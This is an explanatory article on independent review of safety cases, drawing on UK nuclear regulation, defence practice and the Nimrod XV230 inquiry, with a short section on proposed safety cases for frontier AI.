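# Independent safety assessment of AI systems, and what it takes from nuclear and UK defence practice

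## Safety cases and the reasons for outside review

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In the United Kingdom, operators of nuclear reactors, railways and offshore oil platforms write them, and the armed forces require them for equipment. Since 2024 researchers have proposed that companies building the most capable AI systems should write them too. The organisation that writes a safety case usually wants to run the system it describes, so how far the case can be trusted depends heavily on who else reviews it and what they stand to gain or lose.

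Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, date their adoption to 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash of the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Because fixed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing industry, the regulator sets a goal instead of prescribing designs, and the operator chooses how to meet it and shows that the chosen means are sufficient. The spread of this approach makes its advantage look more certain than it is. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate, and say that industries adopt them on face validity,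 because the method looks as if it ought to work.

### Claim, argument, evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's statutory regulator of nuclear safety, expects a safety case to contain claims, arguments and evidence. ONR's *Safety cases*, guidance issued to its inspectors in June 2026, defines a claim as an assertion that the writer can show to be true with appropriate confidence. One example is the claim that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence consists of the supporting facts, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the writer should state its assumptions.

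A decorator who wants to paint above a shop window could make a safety case for her ladder. Her claim is that it will hold her safely at this wall this afternoon. Her argument is that a ladder will not break or slip if it is undamaged, strong enough to hold her and her paint, and standing on firm, level ground. Her evidence is the maker's rating plate, her inspection of each rung and a spirit level reading from the paving. The rating plate supports her claim only because the argument connects the ladder's rated load to the weight of her and her paint.

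The conclusion of a safety case has to concern an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with statements that a design follows a standard or that the developer used the best available tests. Such statements may serve as evidence, but someone still has to explain why they show that the system is safe enough, and the reader should presume it unsafe until that explanation is convincing. The conclusion also holds only within its stated scope, so a decorator who moves her ladder onto gravel needs a new case.

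### Who writes it, who decides, and how safe is enough

The duty holder, the organisation or person answerable for the risk, owns the safety case. In civil nuclear power, this is the company that holds the site licence. It can hire consultants to do the analysis, but under ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), it cannot delegate the prime responsibility for safety. The duty holder is also the main reader of the case, because its directors, engineers and plant operators are supposed to run the site by the limits and instructions set out there.

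Deciding whether to go ahead is a separate job from reviewing the safety case. Nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, whose inspectors judge whether the licensee's case is adequate in law. For AI, Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision. The same body, such as a regulator, can do both of the last two steps.

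The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", not to eliminate all risk. Regulators usually describe this as reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the two phrases as interchangeable for assessment purposes. The duty holder must keep reducing risk until the money, time and trouble needed for further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a decorator using a ladder has to ask a colleague to hold the foot of it, because that takes almost no effort. She probably wouldn't have to put up scaffolding for twenty minutes of painting. Some industries apply ALARP between two fixed limits, an upper one above which the risk is unacceptable however hard it is to reduce, and a lower one below which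 nobody has to do more.

This test leaves the duty holder plenty of room for judgement. The duty holder estimates how much an improvement would cost and how much it would increase safety, and saves money whenever it judges an improvement unreasonable. An outsider therefore has good reason to examine those estimates closely.

### Five roles that people confuse

Several kinds of people check safety work, and their titles overlap badly.

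| Role | What the person examines | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checker | A colleague's task or calculation, for mistakes | The author's own team or management line |
| Independent peer reviewer | Whether the argument and evidence justify the claim | Took no part in producing the case, but may work for the duty holder |
| Auditor of process | Whether people followed the planned procedures | Inside or outside the organisation |
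| Tester | The behaviour of the system itself, or of a part | Inside or outside the organisation |
| Regulator | Whether the duty holder has met its legal duties | A body with formal powers over the duty holder |

"Assessor" serves here as the general word for anyone who independently judges a safety case.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "independent". In research on how workers check one another's tasks, ONR counted a check as independent if the checker stood apart from the task, and gave a supervisor as an example. A supervisor has the same employer as the person being checked, and quite possibly the same deadline. ONR also describes independent challenge as a significant part of an employer's own safety arrangements, and traces it to the legal duty to appoint competent people to assist the employer. In both cases, "independent" means separate from the piece of work, but not necessarily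 from the company.

An auditor checks whether the process was followed, while an assessor judges whether the safety argument is sound. An auditor can find every form signed and every meeting minuted even though the central argument is wrong. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, complained that audits of safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance, and ONR repeats the complaint to its inspectors. Job titles do not reliably reflect this distinction, because an Independent Safety Auditor on a British defence project is supposed to judge the substance as well.

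The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from a joint group of four British professional bodies, says that the assessor judges whether the safety requirements are right for the planned use, and then whether the system meets them. The first judgement matters because a system can pass every test and still have the wrong requirements. Evidence for both judgements can come from audits, project documents, fresh analysis and tests. The group suggests that an assessor may need to watch the test of an especially dangerous property, and may also need to examine the test's objectives, specification and environment.

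Unlike an ordinary reviewer, a regulator can refuse permission or enforce the law. But its acceptance of a long safety case does not prove that an outsider has read all of it. ONR tells inspectors to target and sample, with more effort where the risk is greater, and to consider novelty, uncertainty and the duty holder's past performance.

The terms first, second and third party describe an assessor's relationship to a system, regardless of job title. The first party made the system, the second party buys or operates it, and a third party is an organisation outside both. An AI company that trains a model and runs it for customers is both maker and operator, so a reviewer on its staff cannot be a third party, even one with no role in the project.

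### Why the author is badly placed

Outside review is meant to catch bias and omission, which call for rather different kinds of help.

Bias can come from honest belief. Engineers who have spent years on a design generally think it works, often with good reason, and confirmation bias then leads them to seek and favour evidence that it does. Being asked to argue that the system is safe makes this worse. Haddon-Cave described the resulting documents as "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argued for an aircraft's safety without examining what might make it unsafe. Buhl and colleagues note that in other industries, safety cases without a capable review body have been prone to errors and confirmation bias.

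Incentives can produce the same slant in people who privately have doubts. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described the "apologetic safety case", in which developers explain away a defect because nobody can afford a redesign or defend one politically. ONR's list of warning signs for inspectors includes a "good news culture" and expert judgement aimed at a positive answer. A reviewer from another department may well have different beliefs, but the same employer pays both the reviewer and the developers. Outside review weakens the incentive, though an outsider trained in the same methods may have the same beliefs.

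Omissions are harder to see. Suppose the decorator has set her ladder in front of a door that opens outwards, and the shopkeeper is about to come through it. Her safety case correctly states that the ladder has the right rating, its rungs are sound and the ground is level, but it doesn't mention the door. A reader who checked each statement against its evidence would find no error. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Safety arguments often leave out important considerations or threats, and the people assessing them may not notice.

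Someone who writes a safety case is unlikely to find a missing hazard by rereading it, because she checks her list of hazards with the same knowledge she used to draw it up. Kelly made the related point that building a safety case and attacking its assumptions take different skills, and that too often nobody involved has the skill to attack them.

However, an outsider who lacks the author's blind spots may also lack the knowledge needed to notice that something is missing. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases written by outside consultants who knew little about operating the aircraft and might never have seen the type. Buhl and colleagues expect a similar trade-off inside AI companies, where an ethics board would be more independent than the internal safety team but would have less time and less experience working with the models. Reviewers can use some techniques to look for gaps directly,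 but this still requires someone who understands the system.

### The requirement

The strict requirement is that a competent third party with no financial interest in the verdict should judge the safety case. The assessor must understand both the technology and how to assess its safety. A financial interest is any gain or loss to the assessor that depends on the verdict, including through future work, shares or employment. A consultant paid the same fee whatever the verdict therefore still has a financial interest if an unwelcome finding would lose their firm its next contract.

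The ISA Working Group looks beyond financial interests and says that nothing should affect or call into question the assessor's ability to judge impartially. Assessors who advise a project on how to fix a weakness acquire an interest in that advice succeeding, even if their pay does not depend on it. The group therefore recommends that projects take such advice from a separate consultant.

Neither UK nuclear power nor UK defence fully meets the strict requirement. Nuclear reviewers often work for the operator or take its fees, and the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety in the armed forces, belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

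### How safety cases reached AI

Before 2024, engineers were already writing safety cases for narrow-purpose AI, such as pedestrian-detection software in cars. That year, two papers described how the method might apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

Clymer and colleagues published their paper on safety cases in March. They asked developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use was below a threshold, such as 0.1%. They sorted the possible arguments into four types, using the analogy of protecting a diamond from a potential robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who could not steal it (inability), is in jail (control), or is someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). If none of these arguments is available, the head of a trusted security firm may vouch that the diamond is secure, which corresponds to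 relying on the word of a credible AI adviser (deference).

Buhl and colleagues followed in October with a paper mostly about process and governance. By then, some AI companies had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. A safety case would go further by arguing that a particular system was safe enough and by justifying the framework's thresholds. But these systems are general-purpose, which makes the method harder to apply. Habli and colleagues objected in 2025 that the new work assessed a model's capabilities apart from any specific place of use, whereas a conventional safety case is tied to one.

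Both 2024 papers proposed outside reviewers. Clymer and colleagues wanted third-party experts to write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators would hear both sides as in a trial. They also suggested that outside auditors keep checking after release whether the safety case still held. They called the body that judges the case the "evaluator", which can be confusing because an evaluation in this field usually means a test of the model. Buhl and colleagues thought third parties might supply evidence, answer particular questions for the reviewer or review the entire case. They saw third-party involvement as a goal for a mature safety-case system, and thought companies did not need to wait for such reviewers before writing safety cases.

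Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators fund the teams writing risk cases, whereas Buhl and colleagues gave the example of a developer commissioning a review of its own safety case to show to its board.

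## The Nimrod crash and a failed independent review

The RAF's Nimrod MR2, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, had a safety case and an independent adviser to check it. Both failed to stop the hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and killed all 14 people on board. In December 2007 the Defence Secretary asked Haddon-Cave to examine how that had happened, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

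### The fire and its cause

The crew had just refuelled in flight when they received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke towards the tail at almost the same time. Haddon-Cave (2013) described what followed in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute. The pilots sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar, but the fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody on board could reach and that had no automatic fire extinguishing system. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

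Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation there short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF Board of Inquiry worked out the probable cause from photographs and some recording equipment, and British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions. In the Review's executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the fire was lit by a hot-air duct running through an enclosed bay beside one of the fuel tanks. He was less sure how the fuel got there, but thought an overflow during the refuelling was most likely and a leaking pipe coupling next most likely.

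Engineers had put the fuel and the hot duct close together in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 to feed an extra cooling pack, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave reported that the pipes ran at 400 degrees and that the fleet had been leaking fuel since the 1970s, to the point that people treated leaks as normal. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which he thought should have been a "wake up call".

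### How the safety case was put together

The Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been in service for more than thirty years. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, which had inherited the aircraft from its original makers, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which was responsible for supporting the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, gives the cost as £400,000.

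The safety case was supposed to identify each hazard that could cause a catastrophe, assess how serious it was, and show what would keep it under control. BAE listed the fatal hazard, a fire from the hot duct, as H73, but did not properly assess it. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, so the two shares overlap. For many of the open hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work.

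At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

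The project team still had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards. It judged H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. The team's leader, George Baber, later partly conceded this. He told the coroner that with later knowledge nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

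The safety case did not deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes lay side by side. Nobody from RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. The staff at Kinloss flew and repaired the aircraft, so they had the strongest personal reason to want any faults found.

### What the independent adviser did

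Haddon-Cave thought QinetiQ should have served as the ministry's independent "conscience", but nobody defined that role. The project team failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role.

QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. Its staff asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings and gave the ministry no proper advice. They did not check whether BAE had judged the risks appropriately, or whether BAE's reports contained evidence that the risks were under control. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's work without reading any of those reports, which breached the applicable regulations and standards.

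BAE's misleading presentation had falsely reassured both the ministry and QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave blamed BAE for that. This is a weak excuse for QinetiQ, because the ministry had an adviser so that it would not have to rely on BAE's description of its own work, and QinetiQ relied on that description. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", and singled out its task manager and technical assurance manager for criticism.

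### Independence, scope, competence and diligence

QinetiQ was separate from both BAE and the RAF, but it depended heavily on the ministry for money. The Register (2007), quoting an official report, said that the ministry supplied about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition. QinetiQ was also being privatised during the years of the safety case, and the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) records that the deal offered all staff share incentives.

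This amounts to a financial interest under the strict requirement, but it does not show that anyone at QinetiQ signed in order to keep a customer. It is also unclear what QinetiQ's commercial incentive was. The ministry was buying the safety case from BAE, and a buyer usually wants to hear about faults before accepting the goods. But an adviser who reopened 40% of the hazards would have given an overstretched project team much more work. "Compliant" suggests that QinetiQ went along with what others wanted. Commercial dependence may have been one reason, though the executive summary does not accuse QinetiQ of that.

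The most direct failure was that QinetiQ signed without reading the reports. H73 would still have passed review if an adviser with no financial ties to anyone had done the same. Had QinetiQ read the reports, it would very probably have noticed how much of the analysis was unfinished, even with all its commercial ties. This failure was easier to make because nobody had defined QinetiQ's role or written down which documents it had to read before signing.

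QinetiQ's competence is harder to judge, because Haddon-Cave mostly criticised its staff for things they did not do. If they didn't read a report, we can't tell whether they would have understood it. He criticised the ministry's competence more directly. Its project team let a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision, and failed to act as an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to judge what it is buying. Like QinetiQ, the team also failed to read BAE's reports carefully.

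Everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and the safety case became a matter of filling in the paperwork. Being separate from BAE did not protect QinetiQ against this assumption. QinetiQ's staff would have had a reason to open the reports if they had presumed the aircraft unsafe.

In 1998, a team from the RAF's own Inspectorate of Flight Safety examined the Nimrod fleet and warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The team worked for the operator, so it was not a third party, but it still reported unwelcome findings. Chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, records that the findings were dismissed, in notes of a meeting that September, as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate later disappeared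 during the ministry's reorganisations. The team had not identified the duct hazard, so acting on its warning might not have saved XV230. But the episode makes the role of independence look even more complicated, because the ministry had candid reviewers who were not independent and was free to ignore them.

### The pressures on the ministry

That chapter is mostly about money and reorganisation. After the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its output costs by 20% within about five years. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the Nimrod, and delays to its replacement kept the old aircraft flying past its planned retirement. One former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that an ambitious officer once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be on top of the budget.

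The project team had to find savings as well as support the aircraft safely, and its leader had less supervision than before. Baber told the Review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, but he did not excuse them. He held two former heads of defence logistics particularly responsible for the cuts and their consequences.

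The people who judged the remaining risks, and ruled H73 tolerable, also managed the programme that would have had to pay for reducing those risks. They had a budget to meet, and there were too few checks on them. This was a clearer failure of independence than anything in QinetiQ's commercial position.

### How the criticised organisations replied

In a Ministry of Defence statement on the day of publication, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the mistakes on behalf of the ministry and the RAF. The companies were more guarded. A Bloomberg report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE as saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". This is true in the sense that no one can examine the missing wreckage, but it does not answer the charge that BAE left hazards open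 and concealed how many. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it.

Some critics thought that Haddon-Cave had blamed the wrong people. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an undated, self-published web page, says that he dated the decline in airworthiness from 1998 and disregarded audits and senior officials' evidence to the contrary. If this criticism is correct, the Review may be unfair to some of the officers it names. The dispute has little bearing on whether QinetiQ read the reports.

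The Review's own independence was imperfect. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*, a piece for the London Review of Books, that the Review had no statutory powers, worked from Ministry of Defence premises and used some staff on loan from the ministry. Its conclusions and its naming of individuals nevertheless left him in no doubt that it was independent. Harsh criticism does not prove independence, since a reviewer can be harsh about junior staff to protect their superiors, but Haddon-Cave also criticised senior officers, including a general and an air chief marshal.

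### Safety cases as paperwork

Haddon-Cave thought the problems went well beyond the Nimrod. He found that many military safety cases were far too long, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices or give the report a satisfying "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Cases for old aircraft described them as designed and left out the effects of decades of wear. Secretaries at consultancy firms produced some cases by filling in a standard format, and the completed documents sat on shelves.

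Several of these faults make a reviewer's job harder. A serious hazard is easier to miss among hundreds of minor ones, and a busy reader may rely on the presentation instead of reading a very long report. Diagrams can also make review harder. Haddon-Cave had seen yards-long charts in Goal Structuring Notation, a method of drawing safety arguments as linked boxes, and he warned that such complexity gives false comfort.

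Others had noticed much of this before. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This evidence was reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

Haddon-Cave both criticised and defended safety cases in the Review. He said they had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security, but he also called them invaluable when properly used and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of XV230. No one can test that conclusion directly, but it is plausible, since BAE had already written the relevant hazard down. Critics of safety cases often cite the Review in support. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the Review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor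 to the accident, a description that covers only Haddon-Cave's criticism.

### The recommendations, and what became of them

Haddon-Cave made six recommendations on safety cases:

- The ministry should keep them, provided that it brought them in-house, slimmed them down and had one concise case for the whole life of each aircraft type or other platform, owned by the regulator and backed by a single risk register.
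- It should rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- The regulator and the armed services should draw them up and maintain them, instead of contracting the work out to industry.
- Front-line operators and maintainers should have a major role in this.
- The ministry should rewrite its procedures so that the cases were succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.
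- A new definition should replace the old demand for a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system is safe. A risk case would be "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

He made independence one of four governing principles and wanted it to apply throughout the regulatory system, including to policy, auditing and enforcement. He recommended an independent airworthiness authority and wanted the ministry to repair its relationships with BAE and QinetiQ.

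These two sets of recommendations conflict on one point. Bringing the safety case in-house gives the work to people who know the aircraft, whose knowledge the Nimrod case badly lacked. But a regulator that owns the case and helps to write it would be judging its own work when it decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly. In-house authorship fits better with independent review if the services write the case and someone else assesses it.

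Haddon-Cave said in a 2013 speech that the government had accepted almost all of the recommendations. The Ministry of Defence said in *MOD announces new Air Safety Authority* (2009) that a new Military Aviation Authority would contain an independent body to audit and scrutinise air safety. The authority began work in April 2010. The law firm Irwin Mitchell reported in *New air safety body to be launched* that ministers had also started reviewing the ministry's contract conditions with industry.

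The new name, "risk case", did not catch on in defence, though researchers have since used it for a different kind of document about AI. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses "safety case" and has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) keeps the old term across defence. As for independence, the new authority separated the regulation of military flying from the teams that bought and supported the aircraft, but it remained part of the ministry, as the Defence Safety Authority is today.

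## What separates an independent assessor from the people assessed

After the loss of XV230, a Ministry of Defence working group looked at how projects used Independent Safety Auditors, who are appointed to give an independent opinion on a system's safety. It found that the auditors' roles, scope and level of independence were inconsistent across Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the part of the ministry that buys and maintains equipment. *The Use of Independent Safety Auditors in DE&S* (DE&S, 2011) records this finding and gives projects model wording for contracts.

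The model wording repeats the professional bodies' test, that nothing should call the auditor's impartiality into question. A project can check an auditor's circumstances, though not their state of mind. Pay and shareholdings aside, an independent assessor should have had no part in producing or checking the safety case, share no line manager with the project, have no stake in its schedule, and be free to decide what to examine. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) asks assessors to justify their independence in writing, keep it under review and tell the buyer in writing if a conflict arises.

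### No part in producing or checking the case

Nuclear peer reviewers must have had no part in producing the safety case, because authors tend to miss their own omissions. The code of practice goes a little further by calling for assessors to be separate from the people who design, develop or operate the system.

People more often overlook the rule that an assessor must not have checked the case. Before an engineering team issues a calculation, a colleague usually verifies it. If that colleague later assesses the finished case, she will be looking for errors she has already missed once. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) says that the assessor should normally see the results of the project's own verification and quality checks. The assessor has to judge these results as evidence, and would be judging her own work if she had produced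 them.

Assessors can still do calculations. DE&S expects its auditors to do their own analyses as well as reviewing those of the contractor and the project team, because a second method may expose an error in the first. This becomes a problem if the project then uses the auditor's analysis to fill a gap in its own argument, since nobody independent has checked that analysis. The boundary is already slightly unclear for warships, where the auditor's report forms part of the safety case report. This seems acceptable if readers can tell which judgements are the auditor's.

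### No shared manager

*Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, a conference paper by Peter Froome (2005), gives a practical test of whether an assessor is sheltered from pressure. Froome was a safety consultant who had helped write the 1991 defence standard that created the auditor's role. He thought a searching assessment should improve the assessor's career prospects, not damage them. An assessor whose next promotion depends on the project's director fails this test, however honest they are.

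The most widely used scale of separation comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. It has three grades:

- An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it.
- An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work.
- An independent organisation is separate from the organisations that do the work, in both management and resources.

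The grade required depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which the IEC, the standard's publisher, describes as a target failure measure. At SIL 1, a rarely used safety function must fail less than once in ten demands, and at SIL 4, less than once in ten thousand. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the industrial control systems maker Yokogawa, quotes the standard's table, which is summarised below.

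| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person or department, depending on circumstances |
| SIL 3 | Independent department or organisation, depending on circumstances |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

Even the top grade does not require a third party. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, a support article from another equipment maker, cites a note in the standard that lets a company use its own staff as the "independent organisation" if they have the right skills and their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. An AI company could apparently meet the SIL 4 requirement with an internal review body, but that body would fail the strict requirement for a third party. According to the same note, small companies may have to hire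 an outside firm to find even an independent person.

Defence makes a similar concession. DE&S calls it "highly desirable" for the auditor to come from an organisation totally separate from the contractor. If that is impossible, the project team may justify using another company in the contractor's group, or a department of the contractor that is independent up to board level. The defence standard that DE&S quotes defines the auditor as someone "from an independent organisation", yet the model contract also lets projects choose an "independent department" or "independent person". A project that chooses either of these can say it has an Independent Safety Auditor without meeting the definition.

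Independence up to board level helps because nobody below the board can both set the project's deadline and write the assessor's annual appraisal. But the board also wants the product to succeed, and it can cut the assessor's department or replace its head.

The SIL scale is based on how dangerous a failure would be. It also does not directly account for how badly the project team wants approval, so a project that is two years late may well need a more independent assessor than its SIL indicates.

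Somebody still has to manage the assessor. Froome noticed that assessors may hold back if they think the project dislikes their work, and that the project may keep a useless assessor for fear of being accused of interfering. He suggested judging assessors by how much of the safety argument they have covered, which is sensible because it doesn't depend on whether their findings were welcome.

### No stake in the schedule

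A project manager whose system is due to enter service in June doesn't want to hear in May that a hazard analysis is inadequate. The assessor should be able to say so anyway, and should not be personally responsible for meeting the June date.

The code of practice still requires assessors to plan their work to minimise disruption and delay, though never at the expense of an adequate assessment. It warns them about time pressure from both their own employer and the client. The procurement guidance accepts that some delay may be unavoidable, for example when the project has not left enough time for a proper assessment before a decision.

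The pressure on an assessor often takes the form of a shorter review rather than a request to approve the case. For example, the documents may arrive three weeks late while the date of the approval meeting stays the same. An assessor in this position should report how much they managed to examine and refuse to give an opinion on the rest. The code requires them to say as soon as possible if they lack the resources to do the work satisfactorily.

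### Freedom to set the scope

An assessor with no ties to a project can still miss its worst hazard if the contract excludes the part of the system that contains it. The British guidance is weaker on scope than on the other four conditions. Under the procurement guidance, the buyer sets the scope, including any exclusions and limitations. The assessor then writes a work plan and agrees it with the client.

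Within that boundary, assessors have a good deal of freedom. Froome said that the hiring organisation should let them conduct the audit as they see fit. If an assessor judged the data behind a contractor's claimed failure rates essential to the argument, he thought it unacceptable for the contractor to withhold it on the grounds that analysing data is not an auditor's job. DE&S leaves the choice of methods to the auditor, including interviews, inspections and tracing a requirement through the design. It calls a lack of resources "a poor justification" for limiting an auditor's scope.

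DE&S gives auditors the right and the duty to raise significant concerns outside their agreed scope, and the code extends this to faults an assessor happens to notice in another system. This helps only with problems assessors come across, because it doesn't give them the time or access to look for others.

Written terms are still better than none. QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod was undefined, and DE&S cites Haddon-Cave when it tells projects to always give auditors explicit terms of reference. A reasonable compromise would be for the buyer to propose the boundary of the assessment and the assessor to publish any objection to it with the verdict. Readers would then know if the assessor had wanted to examine the fuel system, for example, but could not.

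### How independence wears away

An assessor can meet all five conditions at the start of an assessment and fail several of them by the end, mostly by helping the people assessed in ordinary ways.

**Advising on the design.** Engineers who hear that their design has a weakness often ask how to fix it. Both the code and DE&S allow assessors to give advice that they would give to any broadly similar project, including good practice, how to interpret a standard and which kinds of analysis might suit. Assessors should not choose between design options or propose a specific way to control a hazard. An assessor may tell the decorator that ladders need firm, level ground, but if he tells her to stand hers on the drain cover, he will be slower to notice that the cover tips.

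An assessor can influence a design choice without recommending an option. The code allows an assessor to explain the consequences of a technology choice, but not to say which technology to use. If there are only two candidates and the assessor explains that one fails without warning, the engineers will know which to pick. The guidance does not resolve this problem, but DE&S asks auditors to record the advice they give, so that a later reader can at least see where a design decision came from.

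Froome described a "classic problem" in which the contractor asks the assessor to rewrite a passage of the safety case that the assessor has rejected. The assessor would then own part of the argument, though the request may seem efficient because the assessor knows what would be acceptable. Froome thought the assessor should explain why the passage fails, point to published standards, papers or similar projects that show how to do it properly, and leave the rewriting to the contractor.

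Agreeing to drafts can weaken an auditor's independence. Project teams like to settle matters as they go, and DE&S's model contract includes the auditor's signed endorsement of key safety decisions and assumptions. An auditor who signs an assumption in the first year and doubts it in the third has to admit a mistake in order to object. DE&S is stricter about meetings where people identify hazards or accept risks. The auditor attends these to observe the process and must not take part in the decisions.

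The nuclear industry has tried to deal with this through wording. The Nuclear Institute's *Peer Review Forum* web page directs members of the cross-industry group to *The UK Nuclear Industry Guide to Peer Review of Safety Cases*, whose March 2022 edition prefers reviewers to "not object" to a proposal rather than "accept" it. "Accept" suggests that the reviewer now shares responsibility for the proposal, whereas "not object" leaves responsibility with the author and lets the reviewer object later, when the evidence is fuller. A project team keen for approval may treat the two phrases as the same, so the reviewer should also record which draft they read and what they had not yet examined.

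Long attachment to one project can weaken an assessor's independence. After several years, the assessor knows the engineers well and has probably won some arguments with them, so the design includes changes the assessor argued for. The procurement guidance mostly favours continuity, asking the supplier to provide the same assessor throughout if possible. It does say that a project lasting more than a few years cannot reasonably expect this and should plan for a successor, but it gives the assessor's career development as the reason. The assessor's familiarity with the engineers and the design is a better reason. A planned handover could preserve the old assessor's knowledge in notes and bring in a new assessor who is not bound by earlier agreements.

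A reviewer who learns that a panel of senior engineers approved the proposal last week has some evidence that it is sound. She also has a strong reason to doubt her own objections, and she knows that raising them will now embarrass more people. But the panel may have approved the proposal because it expected her to review it, in which case each is relying on the other for a check that neither has done. She should therefore write down her own conclusion before she hears the panel's, and the company needs to schedule its reviews so that she can.

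### Competence and distance

The people who understand a system best have usually worked on one like it. For a reactor or a combat aircraft, nearly every suitable assessor may have worked for the company under review, one of its suppliers or a rival. Froome said that a contractor may reasonably refuse an assessor from a competitor, because a non-disclosure agreement cannot make someone forget what they have learned. He accepted that such refusals make it harder to find anyone with the right experience.

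The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) calls for technical skill, suitable behaviour and knowledge of the field. Acceptable evidence of competence includes past projects and service on the field's safety committees. Assessors also make friends in the industry through this work, so competence and attachment to the industry are closely linked, but buyers are still right to ask for such evidence.

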